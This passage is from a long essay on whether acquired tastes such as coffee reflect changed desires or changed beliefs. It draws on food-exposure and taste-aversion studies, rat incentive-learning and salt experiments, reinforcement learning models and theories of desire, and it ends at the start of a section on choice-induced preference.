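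Many people who start drinking coffee expect it to grow on them. If they are right, and their estimates follow this rule, they aren't just discovering what they like. But the test works only if people start with reasonable estimates. If almost every beginner underrates coffee, learning alone would make their estimates rise on average.

Pramanik also proves that some patterns of choice are impossible in any model where tastes evolve independently of observed behaviour. In his example, investors watch how others trade, infer the mood of the market, and change their own preferences, which affects how they trade next. Detecting this kind of feedback would show that behaviour changes what drives people's choices, but not whether the thing that changes is a belief or a desire, because an investor's hidden "preference state" in the example can reflect expected returns and private information as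 well as attitude to risk.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) deals with a different ambiguity. Someone may pick a mediocre coffee because she likes it, or because comparing all the others would take too much effort. The paper gives conditions under which researchers can infer both the distribution of tastes and the cost of information from outside variation in the data. One condition is that the outside factors are unrelated to tastes. The model also assumes that people decide optimally how much to learn.

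The options themselves can also mislead researchers. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows that choices can look irrational because of how people came to face particular menus of options. It proposes using data on how often each menu appears, which researchers usually throw away. The method doesn't yet cover recommendation systems that adjust to a customer's past choices, and these could easily make it look as if the customer has formed a habit. If an app shows Ruth more coffee every time she orders one, her orders may rise while her tastes stay the same. Experimenters who serve everyone the same drinks avoid this problem and can also ask people what they know about a drink, how bitter it tastes and how much they like it.

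## How people come to like foods and drinks they first disliked

From birth, babies like sweet, salty and savoury tastes and reject sour and bitter ones. According to *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children*, these innate responses may steer infants towards energy and protein and away from poisons. Coffee is bitter, so an innate response could explain why Ruth disliked it at 18, without any false belief on her part.

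Ruth may also have had an unhelpful belief. *Cognitive schemas* describes a default expectation that an unfamiliar food won't taste good, which puts people off trying it. Someone who gets over this expectation has learned something, but may enjoy the food exactly as much as she always would have. If Ruth comes to enjoy the bitterness she was born disliking, a corrected expectation can't fully explain the change.

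### Repeated exposure

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if nothing good comes of the encounters. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) found that high-school students' ratings of seven vegetables closely followed how many tons farms produced of each (rank correlation 0.96). But farmers may grow more of the vegetables people already like, so he also ran experiments to test whether exposure itself increases liking.

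In one of Zajonc's experiments, 72 people practised pronouncing what they thought were foreign words. Each person saw 10 words for about two seconds at a time. Two of the words appeared 25 times each, two 10 times, two five times, two twice and two once. Zajonc varied which words appeared most often from person to person, so that a pleasant-sounding word couldn't distort the result. He then told people that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good a thing each one meant. They also rated two words they had never seen. The more often people had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance (F = 5.64, p < 0.001).

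These people were guessing what words meant, so the experiment measured a belief. They may have based their guesses on how much they liked the words, but Zajonc didn't ask them that. Experiments in which people taste things are more direct. *An effective procedure for changing food preferences in 5-7-year-old children* (Horne, Lowe and colleagues, 1995) describes a 1982 experiment in which Pliner gave 24 adults unfamiliar fruit juices. Each person tasted one juice 20 times, another 10 times, a third 5 times, and a fourth only in the final test. People preferred the juices they had tasted more often, but the effect faded within days. If they had simply discovered which juices they liked, we would expect them to remember for longer.

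In the same year, Birch and Marlin let two- and three-year-olds taste five unfamiliar cheeses, each a different number of times (2, 5, 10, 15 or 20). When the children later chose between two of the cheeses, they tended to prefer the one they had tasted more often. A similar study with fruit had the same result.

Birch, McPhee and colleagues (1987), in *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?*, tested whether seeing and smelling a food was enough to make children like it. Over 30 days, children aged about two to five repeatedly looked at three foods for ten seconds at a time and tasted three others. They neither looked at nor tasted a seventh food until the end. Looking at a food made children more likely to choose it by its appearance, but they didn't like its taste any better. Tasting a food increased both their liking for its taste and their likelihood of choosing it by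 appearance. Liking the taste more therefore depended on tasting the food, though the children may only have become less wary of it as they learned it was safe to eat.

Eating is hardly ever a pure case of mere exposure, because it has consequences. A child who tastes cheese also gets calories and probably some attention from an adult.

Psychologists who pooled 268 curves from 81 articles on mere exposure found that liking typically rose with repeated exposure and then fell. This pattern appeared for things people looked at, but not for sounds. An earlier review found that the size of the effect of exposure on liking depends on how complex the thing is, how old the people are and how long researchers wait before asking for ratings.

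The time between tastings can also affect how much people like a taste. In *Effects of Exposure and Context on Hedonics of Olfactory-Taste Mixtures* (1982), 12 people rated the pleasantness of salt solutions, solutions of the odorant citral, and mixtures of the two. They gave lower ratings when they tasted the whole set again within the hour, but disliked the same samples less after a break of about two weeks. Hume similarly wrote that custom makes unpleasant things pleasant, but can make good food boring if it goes on too long.

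### Eating more and liking more

Most trials of exposure outside the laboratory try to get children to eat vegetables, and some work well. *The importance of exposure for healthy eating in childhood* reports large increases in how much five- to seven-year-olds liked and ate raw red pepper. But children can eat more of a food without liking it more.

*To Taste or Not to Taste* (2025), a review of studies in the American preschool programme Head Start, includes a trial with jicama, a crunchy root vegetable. Over two years, the share of children who called jicama "yummy" rose from 54.7 to 77.4 percent in the intervention group and from 39.1 to 50.8 percent in the control group. The amount children ate changed differently in the two groups over time (p < 0.005), but the difference in liking could have been due to chance (p = 0.198). The programme may still have affected liking, but we can't infer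 that from how much the children ate.

In another recent study, *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* (2025), preschoolers did sixteen activities with the same four vegetables over ten months and came to like the vegetables less. Their teachers thought the children had grown tired of them. *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* found 13 articles on repeated exposure, most of which reported some success, though not all of the gains lasted. In three studies, children in the control group also started eating more of the vegetables, so results from studies without a control group are hard to interpret. One such study is *Effect of Herbs and Spices on Acceptance, Preference, and Intake of Vegetables* (2026). After a term of seasoned vegetables at school, 93.9 percent of students said they would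 eat the school's dill-flavoured broccoli again, up from 82.1 percent.

Rewards make the difference between eating and liking easier to see. Horne and colleagues worked with four children who each refused six foods. The children watched videos in which older children called the Food Dudes praised certain foods, and they won prizes for eating at least three-quarters of a portion. One child ate celery, kiwi fruit and black-eye beans every time there was a prize for it. When the prizes stopped, the child went back to refusing the celery and beans but kept eating all the kiwi fruit, and still ate all of it six months after a second round of prizes.

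The child presumably ate celery for the prizes, which makes the preference for celery a derived preference. The preference for kiwi fruit looks more like an acquired taste, but it could also be preference discovery. A child who refuses to taste kiwi fruit can't find out that he likes it, just as players in Delaney and colleagues' experiment never learned the value of fruits they didn't buy.

Requiring children to eat one food to get another can make the first less attractive. Newman and Taylor, in a 1992 experiment described by Horne and colleagues, used two snacks that children initially liked equally. Children who had to eat one snack to get the other came to prefer the snack they had earned. Children who ate the snacks in a fixed order, without one being a condition for the other, still liked them about equally. Perhaps the first group reasoned that a snack must be bad if adults have to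 bribe people to eat it. If so, a belief affected how much they liked a food, though the experiment didn't measure their beliefs.

### Flavours from before birth

Some flavour learning happens too early to be the result of persuasion. In a randomised trial by Mennella and colleagues, one group of mothers drank carrot juice during the last three months of pregnancy, another drank it during the first months of breastfeeding, and a comparison group drank only water. The babies tried carrot-flavoured cereal when they were five to eight months old. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* reports that babies whose mothers had drunk carrot juice in either period showed less aversion to the cereal than those in the comparison group.

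Flavours from a mother's food reach both the amniotic fluid and her milk, and babies notice them. *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* describes an experiment in which babies fed for 25 percent longer and drank 20 percent more when their mothers' milk tasted of vanilla. *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that what babies learn about flavours in the womb carries over into their first year, although the effect did not appear on every measure of how they react.

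Mennella's group also gave babies a bad-tasting formula made from broken-down proteins, starting at different ages and for different lengths of time. According to *You Are What You (First) Eat*, the results show a sensitive period before four months of age, when exposure to a flavour determines whether babies find it pleasant.

These findings are a difficulty for the view that wanting something is judging it good. A fetus that swallows carrot-flavoured fluid can't, in any ordinary sense, judge that carrots are good. Oddie's version, on which desires are appearances of value, has less difficulty, because carrots might seem good to a baby who makes no judgments about them. Stigler and Becker could say that the babies built up consumption capital before birth. People would then have different stocks of it before they had made any choices, so identical tastes would lead them to want different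 foods from the start.

### Pairing flavours with sugar and calories

Many people start drinking coffee with plenty of sugar and later do without it. They may come to like the flavour because they have tasted it together with sweetness. Zellner, Rozin and colleagues (1983), in *Conditioned Enhancement of Human's Liking for Flavor by Pairing with Sweetness*, tested this by giving people 24 small samples of one flavour with sugar and 24 of another flavour without it. People then rated both flavours, with and without sugar. In three studies, people's liking for the flavour that had come with sugar increased relative to the other, both on the same day and a week later. In two of the three, people also came to like the flavour they had tasted without sugar more than they had at first, as we would expect from mere exposure.

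The ratings without sugar are important because people can taste that the sugar is missing. If they like the flavour more than before, they aren't just expecting sweetness. In terms of basic and derived preferences, they came to like the flavour because it came with a sweetness they enjoyed, but their liking no longer depends on getting that sweetness.

Calories, like sweetness, can create a preference for a food or drink. *You Are What You (First) Eat* describes mice that cannot taste sweetness because of a genetic change but still develop a preference for sugar, based only on its calories. Other mice came to prefer drinks with no nutritional value after researchers put sugar directly into their stomachs.

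This raises the possibility that people like coffee and chocolate only for what the drugs in them do. Michener and Rozin (1994) tested this with chocolate cravings. Capsules of cocoa contain chocolate's drugs, such as caffeine and theobromine, but people can't taste them. White chocolate has fat and sugar but lacks the drugs. Rozin gives the average drop in craving, on a 100-point scale, in a set of lecture slides:

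| What people had | Drop in craving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Starch capsules | 19 |
| Cocoa capsules | 16 |
| White chocolate | 42 |
| White chocolate and cocoa capsules | 43 |
| Milk chocolate | 62 |

The cocoa capsules satisfied cravings no better than starch, and adding them to white chocolate made almost no difference. People seem to have craved the experience of eating chocolate rather than the drugs in it. The test is similar to offering Ruth decaffeinated coffee to find out whether she likes the flavour. The drugs could still have helped people acquire the taste.

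### Do people have to notice the pairing?

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because they have encountered it together with something they already like or dislike. For example, they can come to like coffee by drinking it with sugar, and perhaps a tune by hearing it during a happy evening. Psychologists disagree about whether this happens when people haven't noticed the pairing.

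If pairing coffee with sugar makes people like coffee only when they notice the pairing, a belief may be involved. They might think that coffee goes with sugar and conclude that coffee must be good. If the pairing also works on people who don't notice it, they can't be drawing that conclusion. Researchers usually have to ask people afterwards what they noticed, and the answers can mislead. Someone may have noticed the pairing and forgotten it, or may never have noticed it but guess correctly that the drink she now likes was the sweet one.

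There is better evidence that dislikes can be acquired without noticing, at least in rats. Bernstein (1994), in *Development of food aversions during illness*, cites experiments in which rats came to avoid a taste even though they were under full anaesthesia while a toxic drug made them ill. They can't have noticed the illness or reasoned about its cause. These experiments don't show whether people can acquire likings without noticing.

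Even if people have to notice that coffee comes with sugar before they start to like coffee, their new liking need not be a belief about what is good. In noticing this, they only come to believe that the two go together.

### Chilli

Chilli is a harder case than juice or cheese, because it causes pain. The psychologist Paul Rozin noticed in Mexico that almost everyone in a village over the age of five or six liked the burn. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes him as saying that none of the village's animals preferred chilli, although they ate it every day in leftovers. If he was right about the animals, exposure alone wasn't enough to make them like chilli. He and Keith Kennel later tested two chimpanzees who lived among people, and reported the results in "Acquired preferences for piquant foods by chimpanzees".

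*The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (Rozin and Schiller, 1980) draws on interviews, observations and measurements in Mexico and the United States. Rozin and Schiller concluded that eating gradually increasing amounts of chilli seems to be enough for people to acquire the taste. They also found that people who like chilli still feel the burn, and have come to like the sensation that puts other people off.

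Later studies suggest that the sensation does change somewhat. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli hot, activates receptors on nerves that detect pain. *Integrating TRPV1 Receptor Function with Capsaicin Psychophysics* explains that several doses in a row feel increasingly hot, but after a 15-minute break another dose feels milder than the first. People who eat a lot of chilli may also become less sensitive over the longer term. In an experiment by Nolden and Hayes, 82 adults rated eight strengths of capsaicin. *Spicy Personality* (2026) reports that frequent chilli eaters felt less burn than the others and liked it more.

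Reduced pain may not be the only reason people come to like chilli. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (2022) cites a study by Ludy and Mattes in which people who ate spicy food rated the same samples as hotter than other people did. They were also better at telling strengths apart, as Stigler and Becker would expect if people build up skill by eating chilli. The study doesn't show whether this skill made them like chilli or they became skilled by eating what they already liked.

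Rozin reports that among people who liked the burn of chilli at least moderately, 43 percent agreed that their favourite level was about the highest they could stand before it became too painful. Learning to tolerate chilli would not give people a reason to seek out such a strong burn, and Rozin lists desensitisation as "not sufficient" to explain why they like it. One could check this by giving each person a dose that they rate as moderately hot, so that regular eaters get more capsaicin than beginners. If the regular eaters still enjoy it more, the difference isn't in how much it burns.

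Rozin and Schiller considered several explanations for the new enjoyment. Chilli makes bland food tastier, people eat it in good company, and it may have pleasant effects after a meal, so the enjoyment could come from pairing the burn with other things people like. They also suggested that people enjoy chilli because they realise the burn is harmless, much as they enjoy the fear on a roller coaster. If so, a belief helps to turn pain into pleasure. But most people who try chilli for the first time already know that it won't injure them and still dislike it, so the belief might be necessary but not enough.

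It is also unclear what chilli eaters have come to like. On Bradley's model of changing desires, someone who comes to like the burn itself should find all kinds of spicy food more attractive, if her other attitudes stay the same. In Rozin's figures for American students, 54 percent ate chilli on pizza and 47 percent with meat or fish, but only 4 percent ate it with fruit or sweets. The students may like the burn only in certain dishes, or they may rarely have come across chilli in fruit.

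### Disliking a food that wasn't to blame

People can lose a taste much faster than they acquire one. A single bout of illness after eating a food can be enough to cause what psychologists call a conditioned taste aversion, even if the illness comes hours after the meal. In a survey that Bernstein cites, 38 percent of people said they had had at least one food aversion, usually after an upset stomach. She thinks people may often form aversions to coffee and other foods with a strong smell, and she reports that they do so much more readily with unfamiliar foods than with familiar ones. In mice, according to an article in The Transmitter, feeling sick reactivates brain cells that responded to a new flavour, which may explain why unfamiliar foods are more affected.

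Bernstein had tested the effect in children with cancer, in an experiment she published in 1978 (Roitman, 2022, *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*). Some children ate an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream called Mapletoff before chemotherapy that would cause nausea or vomiting. Others played with a toy before the same kind of chemotherapy. Another group ate Mapletoff before a kind of chemotherapy that didn't upset their stomachs.

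Two to four weeks later, Bernstein offered the children a choice between eating Mapletoff and playing with a toy. Those who had eaten it before the nauseating treatment were much less likely to choose it than the others. *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* reports the difference as z = 3.06 (p ≤ 0.001). So neither the ice cream nor the treatment alone was enough to put children off Mapletoff. In a later test, children could eat Mapletoff or Hawaiian Delight, another unusual ice cream. Those who had been sick after Mapletoff ate as much ice cream overall as the others, but less of it was Mapletoff.

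Experiments with adults had similar results. Bernstein says such aversions "seem to defy cognition", because people develop them even though they know the food didn't make them ill. The same thing happened to Ruth after her stomach bug.

People can dislike a food they think is harmless, but they can also like one they think is harmful, as some people with food allergies do. Bernstein describes a survey by Pelchat and Rozin of people who avoid foods they are allergic to. Those whose allergy caused nausea said they disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores knew the food was bad for them and avoided it, but they liked its taste as much as ever and wished they could eat it.

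This is good evidence that liking can be separate from belief, but it has gaps. The Mapletoff experiment measured what children chose, while the claim that people know the food didn't make them ill comes from Bernstein's later review. Researchers also dispute whether nausea is especially effective at causing aversions. *No unique role of nausea attributed to eating a food* found no evidence that it is when researchers asked members of the public about symptoms first and about dislikes on a later occasion. People may sometimes name nausea as the cause because of their own theories about how the body works. Batsell and Brown (1998), in *Human Flavor-Aversion Learning*, compared ordinary aversions with "cognitive" ones, which can come from experiences such as being forced to eat something. None of this undermines the evidence from allergy sufferers who still like foods that give them hives.

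Someone who identifies wants with beliefs could explain the children's choice by their true belief that Mapletoff would now taste disgusting to them. Some chemotherapy patients even feel sick when they encounter a drink they associate with treatment, so avoiding it can be sensible. But the belief doesn't explain why the children stopped liking the taste, because they would have no reason to hold it unless their reaction had already changed.

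Like Ruth's stomach bug, the experiment suggests that knowledge and skill don't explain every change of taste. The children could presumably still recognise the flavour of Mapletoff, but it had become unpleasant.

### An experiment that would separate the four views

Hardly any of these studies measured beliefs, skill, sensation and liking in the same people. A better experiment could start with a few hundred adults who have rarely drunk coffee and dislike it. Researchers would randomly divide them into four groups for two months. One group would drink a small unsweetened coffee every day. A second would learn why enthusiasts think coffee is so good, but wouldn't taste any. A third would learn to tell coffees apart by smell, and the fourth would do none of these things.

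Before and after, everyone would taste the same coffee without knowing what it was. They would rate how bitter it was and how much they liked it, and try to match it to other samples. They would also say how good they thought coffee was in general. They could then choose in private between a decaffeinated coffee and another drink, which would show whether they wanted coffee for its flavour. Researchers would repeat these tests several months later, because the effect Pliner found faded within days.

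| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The drinkers like and choose coffee more, but their opinion of it, their skill and the bitterness they taste stay the same | Tastes themselves change, without a change of belief |
| People like coffee more only to the extent that they get better at telling coffees apart | Stigler and Becker's view that skill changes and tastes stay fixed |
| The group that learned about coffee thinks it is better, and likes and chooses it more | Wanting follows belief about what is good |
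| The same group thinks coffee is better, but likes and chooses it no more than before | Wants and beliefs are separate |

The third result wouldn't refute the Humean theory by itself, because these people might already have wanted sophisticated pleasures. As in Roberta's case, researchers would have to measure such wants at the start.

Stigler and Becker could also accept the first result, as long as the drinkers wanted enjoyment, not coffee, for its own sake. Finding cases where wanting and enjoyment occur separately, as they can in animals' brains, would help test this.

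## How animals learn what an outcome is worth to them

Researchers control nearly everything a laboratory rat eats and learns, so they can try to change its wants and its beliefs one at a time. A rat that presses a lever for food may have learned only a tendency to press, or it may have learned both that pressing brings food and how much the food is worth to it. Only in the second case could the rat come to want the food more, and press more to get it, without learning anything new about the lever.

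### Learning what food is worth when hungry

The psychologist Bernard Balleine published an experiment in 1992 that tests this. It went as follows:

1. Rats that had plenty to eat learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them.
2. Some of the rats then ate this food while hungry, without having to press for it.
3. Balleine made the rats hungry and let them press the lever again, but no food came. They therefore couldn't learn anything new about the food during the test.

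Psychologists use the term incentive learning for learning what an outcome is worth by experiencing it in the relevant bodily state. In one experiment, two groups of rats learned that pressing a lever brought food. Hunger had no detectable effect on pressing in rats that had only ever eaten this food when full. Rats that had already eaten a free meal of it while hungry pressed significantly more. The free meal taught them nothing more about the lever, so it could only have taught them what the food was worth when they were hungry.

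In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) found the same effect when a drink lost value. They gave 32 rats a flavoured solution, half of them while thirsty and half after plenty of water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. In the final test, which again had no rewards, only half of each group were thirsty. The table shows how much they pressed, as a percentage of their pressing in the last training session.

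| State in which rats first drank the solution | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Only the rats in the bottom right cell pressed reliably less than the others. They had already learned that the solution is worth little to a rat that isn't thirsty.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested whether rats act on what a drink is worth to them or are only excited by a cage that reminds them of it. They trained rats on two levers, each for a different drink. The rats had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were thirsty and could choose, they favoured the lever for the drink they had tasted while thirsty. Both drinks had come in the same cage, so general excitement wouldn't explain the difference. The rats must have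 combined what each lever led to with what each drink was worth. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that theories of this kind of learning can capture how we explain human decisions by beliefs and desires.

Incentive learning can be described as preference discovery, as well as learning a want when the belief was already there. When Lopez and Paredes-Olay let a lever deliver drinks again, thirsty rats pressed much more than other rats, whether or not they had tasted the drink while thirsty before the test. So the drink was probably more rewarding to any thirsty rat from the first sip, and the inexperienced rats did not know beforehand that it would be. They resemble Alice in Delaney and colleagues' model, except that a rat has to learn a separate value for each bodily state.

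### An instant change of attitude to salt

Rats don't always need this experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the walls. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat got sugar solution, and after the third, it got nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

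After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, though such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as they always had. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

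The rats learned nothing about the lever between the last day of training and the test. It still signaled salt, but they now wanted to be near it. This is stronger evidence than Balleine's experiment that wants can change without a change in beliefs, because Balleine's rats needed at least one new piece of information.

### Why both results can stand

The two experiments differ in several ways besides the food.

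| | Balleine's experiment | The salt experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What rats learned | Pressing a lever brings food | The appearance of a lever means salt is coming |
| What researchers measured | Pressing to get the food | Approaching the lever |
| How the outcome arrived | The rat had to walk to it | Straight into the rat's mouth |
| Whether rats had to taste the outcome in the new state | Yes | No |

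In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson had already proposed that animals have two kinds of motivation. In the first, a signal for food or drink affects an animal according to its current bodily state, even if the animal has never had that food or drink in that state. The salt lever was such a signal. In the second, the animal acts to get something, as when it pressed Balleine's lever for food, and relies on a value that it has to learn.

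Salt alone can't explain the difference. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats short of salt didn't act to get it until they had tasted it in that state. In some apparent exceptions, rats without that experience did press a lever more when short of salt. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 1983 investigation of one such case by Dickinson and a colleague. Some of their rats had pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while others had pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. When short of salt, both groups pressed equally often. They seem to have pressed because they were in a place where salt used to come, not because they knew that pressing brought it.

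The essay also emphasises how soon the outcome follows an action. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened it. So a rat's want could be up to date for opening the flap and, at the same time, out of date for pressing the lever. The flap may have smelled of food, which could explain the difference, but the essay reports later experiments confirming that closeness to the outcome matters.

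Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate some watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got near the stalls. If Ruth's stomach bug had worked the same way, she might have set off for a café as usual, then felt sick at the door and turned back.

Rats didn't need incentive learning when researchers used a weaker sugar solution, perhaps because it tasted enough like the water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. The LessWrong essay suggests that Robinson and Berridge's rats might also have generalised, if they had ever eaten slightly salty food when slightly short of salt. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* claims that no other food is known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal depending on its bodily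 state, so we shouldn't assume that a taste for coffee could reverse as quickly.

### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists often measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face and paws. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, and gapes when it tastes something disgusting. In the salt experiment, liking and wanting rose together. Most of the rats made some "liking" movements when they saw the salt lever, and many more when they later tasted the salt.

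Studies of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, can separate wanting a reward from liking it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier research and added a study of dopamine-depleted rats. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop feeding themselves, but they still show the usual signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, researchers gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. A signal that sugar was coming no longer made the rats go to where the sugar would arrive, but they found it as palatable as ever, and hunger still made it more palatable.

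Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull that makes a reward, or a signal for it, hard to ignore. They use quotation marks because they mean something narrower than ordinary desire. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and pleasure to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on dopamine. They think drug addiction is essentially an excess of "wanting", which can grow without any increase in pleasure. In *Dissecting components of reward* (2009), Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge treat learning as a third component of reward that can also vary separately.

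This is a problem for the idea that enjoyment is the only thing we want for its own sake. If it were, Ruth's wants would follow how much she enjoyed things, or at least how much she expected to enjoy them. But a rat without dopamine doesn't go and get sugar, even though it enjoys it, and an addict may feel drawn to a drug that he knows he will barely enjoy. Feeling drawn to something isn't the same as preferring it, though. The addict might, all things considered, prefer to stay away, and economists who think enjoyment explains our considered preferences could say that the pull of the drug only interferes with them.

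### Reward, model and learned value

Reinforcement learning is a mathematical theory of how an animal or a machine can learn from reward. It makes it easier to say which parts of a rat's mind are like wants and which are like beliefs. Three parts matter here:

- The reward signal is a number that measures how good or bad the present moment is. A rule called the reward function determines it.
- The model is a record of what leads to what, such as that pressing the lever produces a pellet half the time.
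- A learned value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from an action or a situation.

Suppose a pellet gives a full rat a reward of 2 and a hungry rat a reward of 10. A rat that has trained only when full has received an average of 1 per press. It could store that average and nothing else, and correct it slightly after each press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the rat is hungry and a press produces a pellet, the value of pressing rises to 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. But a free pellet doesn't change that value, because the rat hasn't pressed anything. This kind of learning, called model-free, can't explain why free food made Balleine's hungry rats press more.

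A model-based learner calculates the value of pressing when it needs to. Before the rat has eaten a pellet while hungry, the only value it has stored for pellets is 2, so pressing is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 even when the rat is hungry. Incentive learning occurs when the rat eats a free pellet while hungry. It can then use 10 instead, so pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Salt requires something more, because the rats had no good experience of it to remember. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a term for the animal's current bodily state. Leaving out later rewards, the pull of a signal is

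*r* + log κ

where *r* is what the animal has learned from past experience and κ depends on its bodily state. If *r* is −3 for the salt lever and κ is 1, the pull is −3, and the rat keeps away. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, the pull is about +2, and the rat approaches. But κ must rise only for salt, since the rats didn't change their attitude to the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, infer that the rats had stored what each lever predicted as well as how bad or good it had been. A single stored value of −3 wouldn't have been enough.

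The model is the part most like belief, because it can be accurate or inaccurate and should change if the lever stops working. The reward function is a better candidate for a fixed want. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution has built in some rewards and punishments, such as food and pain. These can depend on bodily state even if the rule that sets them stays the same. For example, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a function that tracks how far the body is from a healthy balance. Say the ideal sodium level is 100, and the reward is the amount by which a mouthful brings the rat closer to it. A mouthful that adds 10 is worth −10 to a rat at 100 and +10 to a rat at 80. The rat's preference between salt and no salt has reversed but the rule hasn't changed, which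 makes the rule a very good example of a stable taste in Stigler and Becker's sense.

A learned value combines how likely an outcome is with how much it is worth. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 1, the lever may produce a pellet worth 2 half the time, or one worth 10 a tenth of the time, and nobody could tell which from the stored value alone. Like a belief, a learned value changes when reward doesn't turn out as predicted, and like a want, it moves the animal to act. In that respect it resembles a besire, a single state that is both belief and desire, though recording how rewarding something has been isn't the same as judging it good.

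Real brains seem to use both kinds of learning. After extensive training, rats may keep pressing for food they no longer want, and *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of incentive learning depends on how much the rats have trained. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024) finds signs of both model-based and model-free learning in rats' dopamine release. The LessWrong essay (updated January 2026) casts doubt on whether this distinction from computer science suits brains. It proposes that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is good for the animal in its present state, in response to predictions from the parts of the brain that learn. On this account, a thirsty rat can know that sugar water is coming and have the circuits that make drinking good, but not press, because the prediction never reaches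 those circuits. This would separate wants from beliefs even more sharply than the standard theory does.

### Schroeder's theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks that reward is what makes a state a desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that we tend to act on our desires, feel pleasure when we satisfy them, and learn from satisfying them the way we learn from rewards. He treats action and pleasure as typical effects of desire, whereas some philosophers define desire by one or the other. On his theory, roughly, Ruth wants the taste of coffee for its own sake if perceiving or thinking of that taste causes her brain to produce a signal that drives reward learning. The taste produced no such signal when she was 18. If it now produces one by itself, and not just because it predicts caffeine, she has acquired a basic desire.

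This makes desires different from beliefs about what is good, since someone could believe that coffee is good without her brain treating it as a reward. Schroeder argues that the two are distinct in his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book. His theory is also consistent with the salt experiment, because the rats could want salt before it had ever rewarded them if their brains were already disposed to treat it as a reward.

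Lauria and Deonna are less convinced, and list the idea that the reward system is the key to desire among the dogmas that philosophers should re-examine. One reason for doubt is that Schroeder identified the reward signal with dopamine release, but Berridge and Robinson concluded that learning from reward doesn't require dopamine. Many neuroscientists disagree, and even if Berridge and Robinson are right, Schroeder might be able to find another signal. Another reason for doubt doesn't depend on what neuroscientists find. We can imagine an animal that searches for food when hungry, becomes distressed when it finds none and calms down when it eats, but never learns from reward. Most of us would say that it wants food, but Schroeder would have to say that it only acts as if it did.

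## Whether choosing a thing makes people like it more

When a thirsty rat favours one of two levers, researchers take its behaviour as evidence of what it already wants. We would normally say the same about Ruth when she orders coffee instead of tea. But ordering coffee might also help make her prefer it, so her preference could be partly a result of her orders as well as a cause of them.

### Brehm's experiment

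In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of products, choose between two of them, and then rate the whole set again. People tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this change the spreading of alternatives, and later experiments found it with art prints, jobs and smells.

According to Lee and Holyoak (2023), psychologists have commonly explained this effect by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant state that arises when a person's thoughts or actions conflict. Suppose Ruth likes a toaster and a coffee maker equally and takes the coffee maker. The toaster's good points and the coffee maker's flaws now conflict with her choice. To feel better, she comes to like the coffee maker more and the toaster less. The theory predicts that the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items will widen more after a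 hard choice than after an easy one, and experimenters have usually found that it does.

### Chen and Risen's objection

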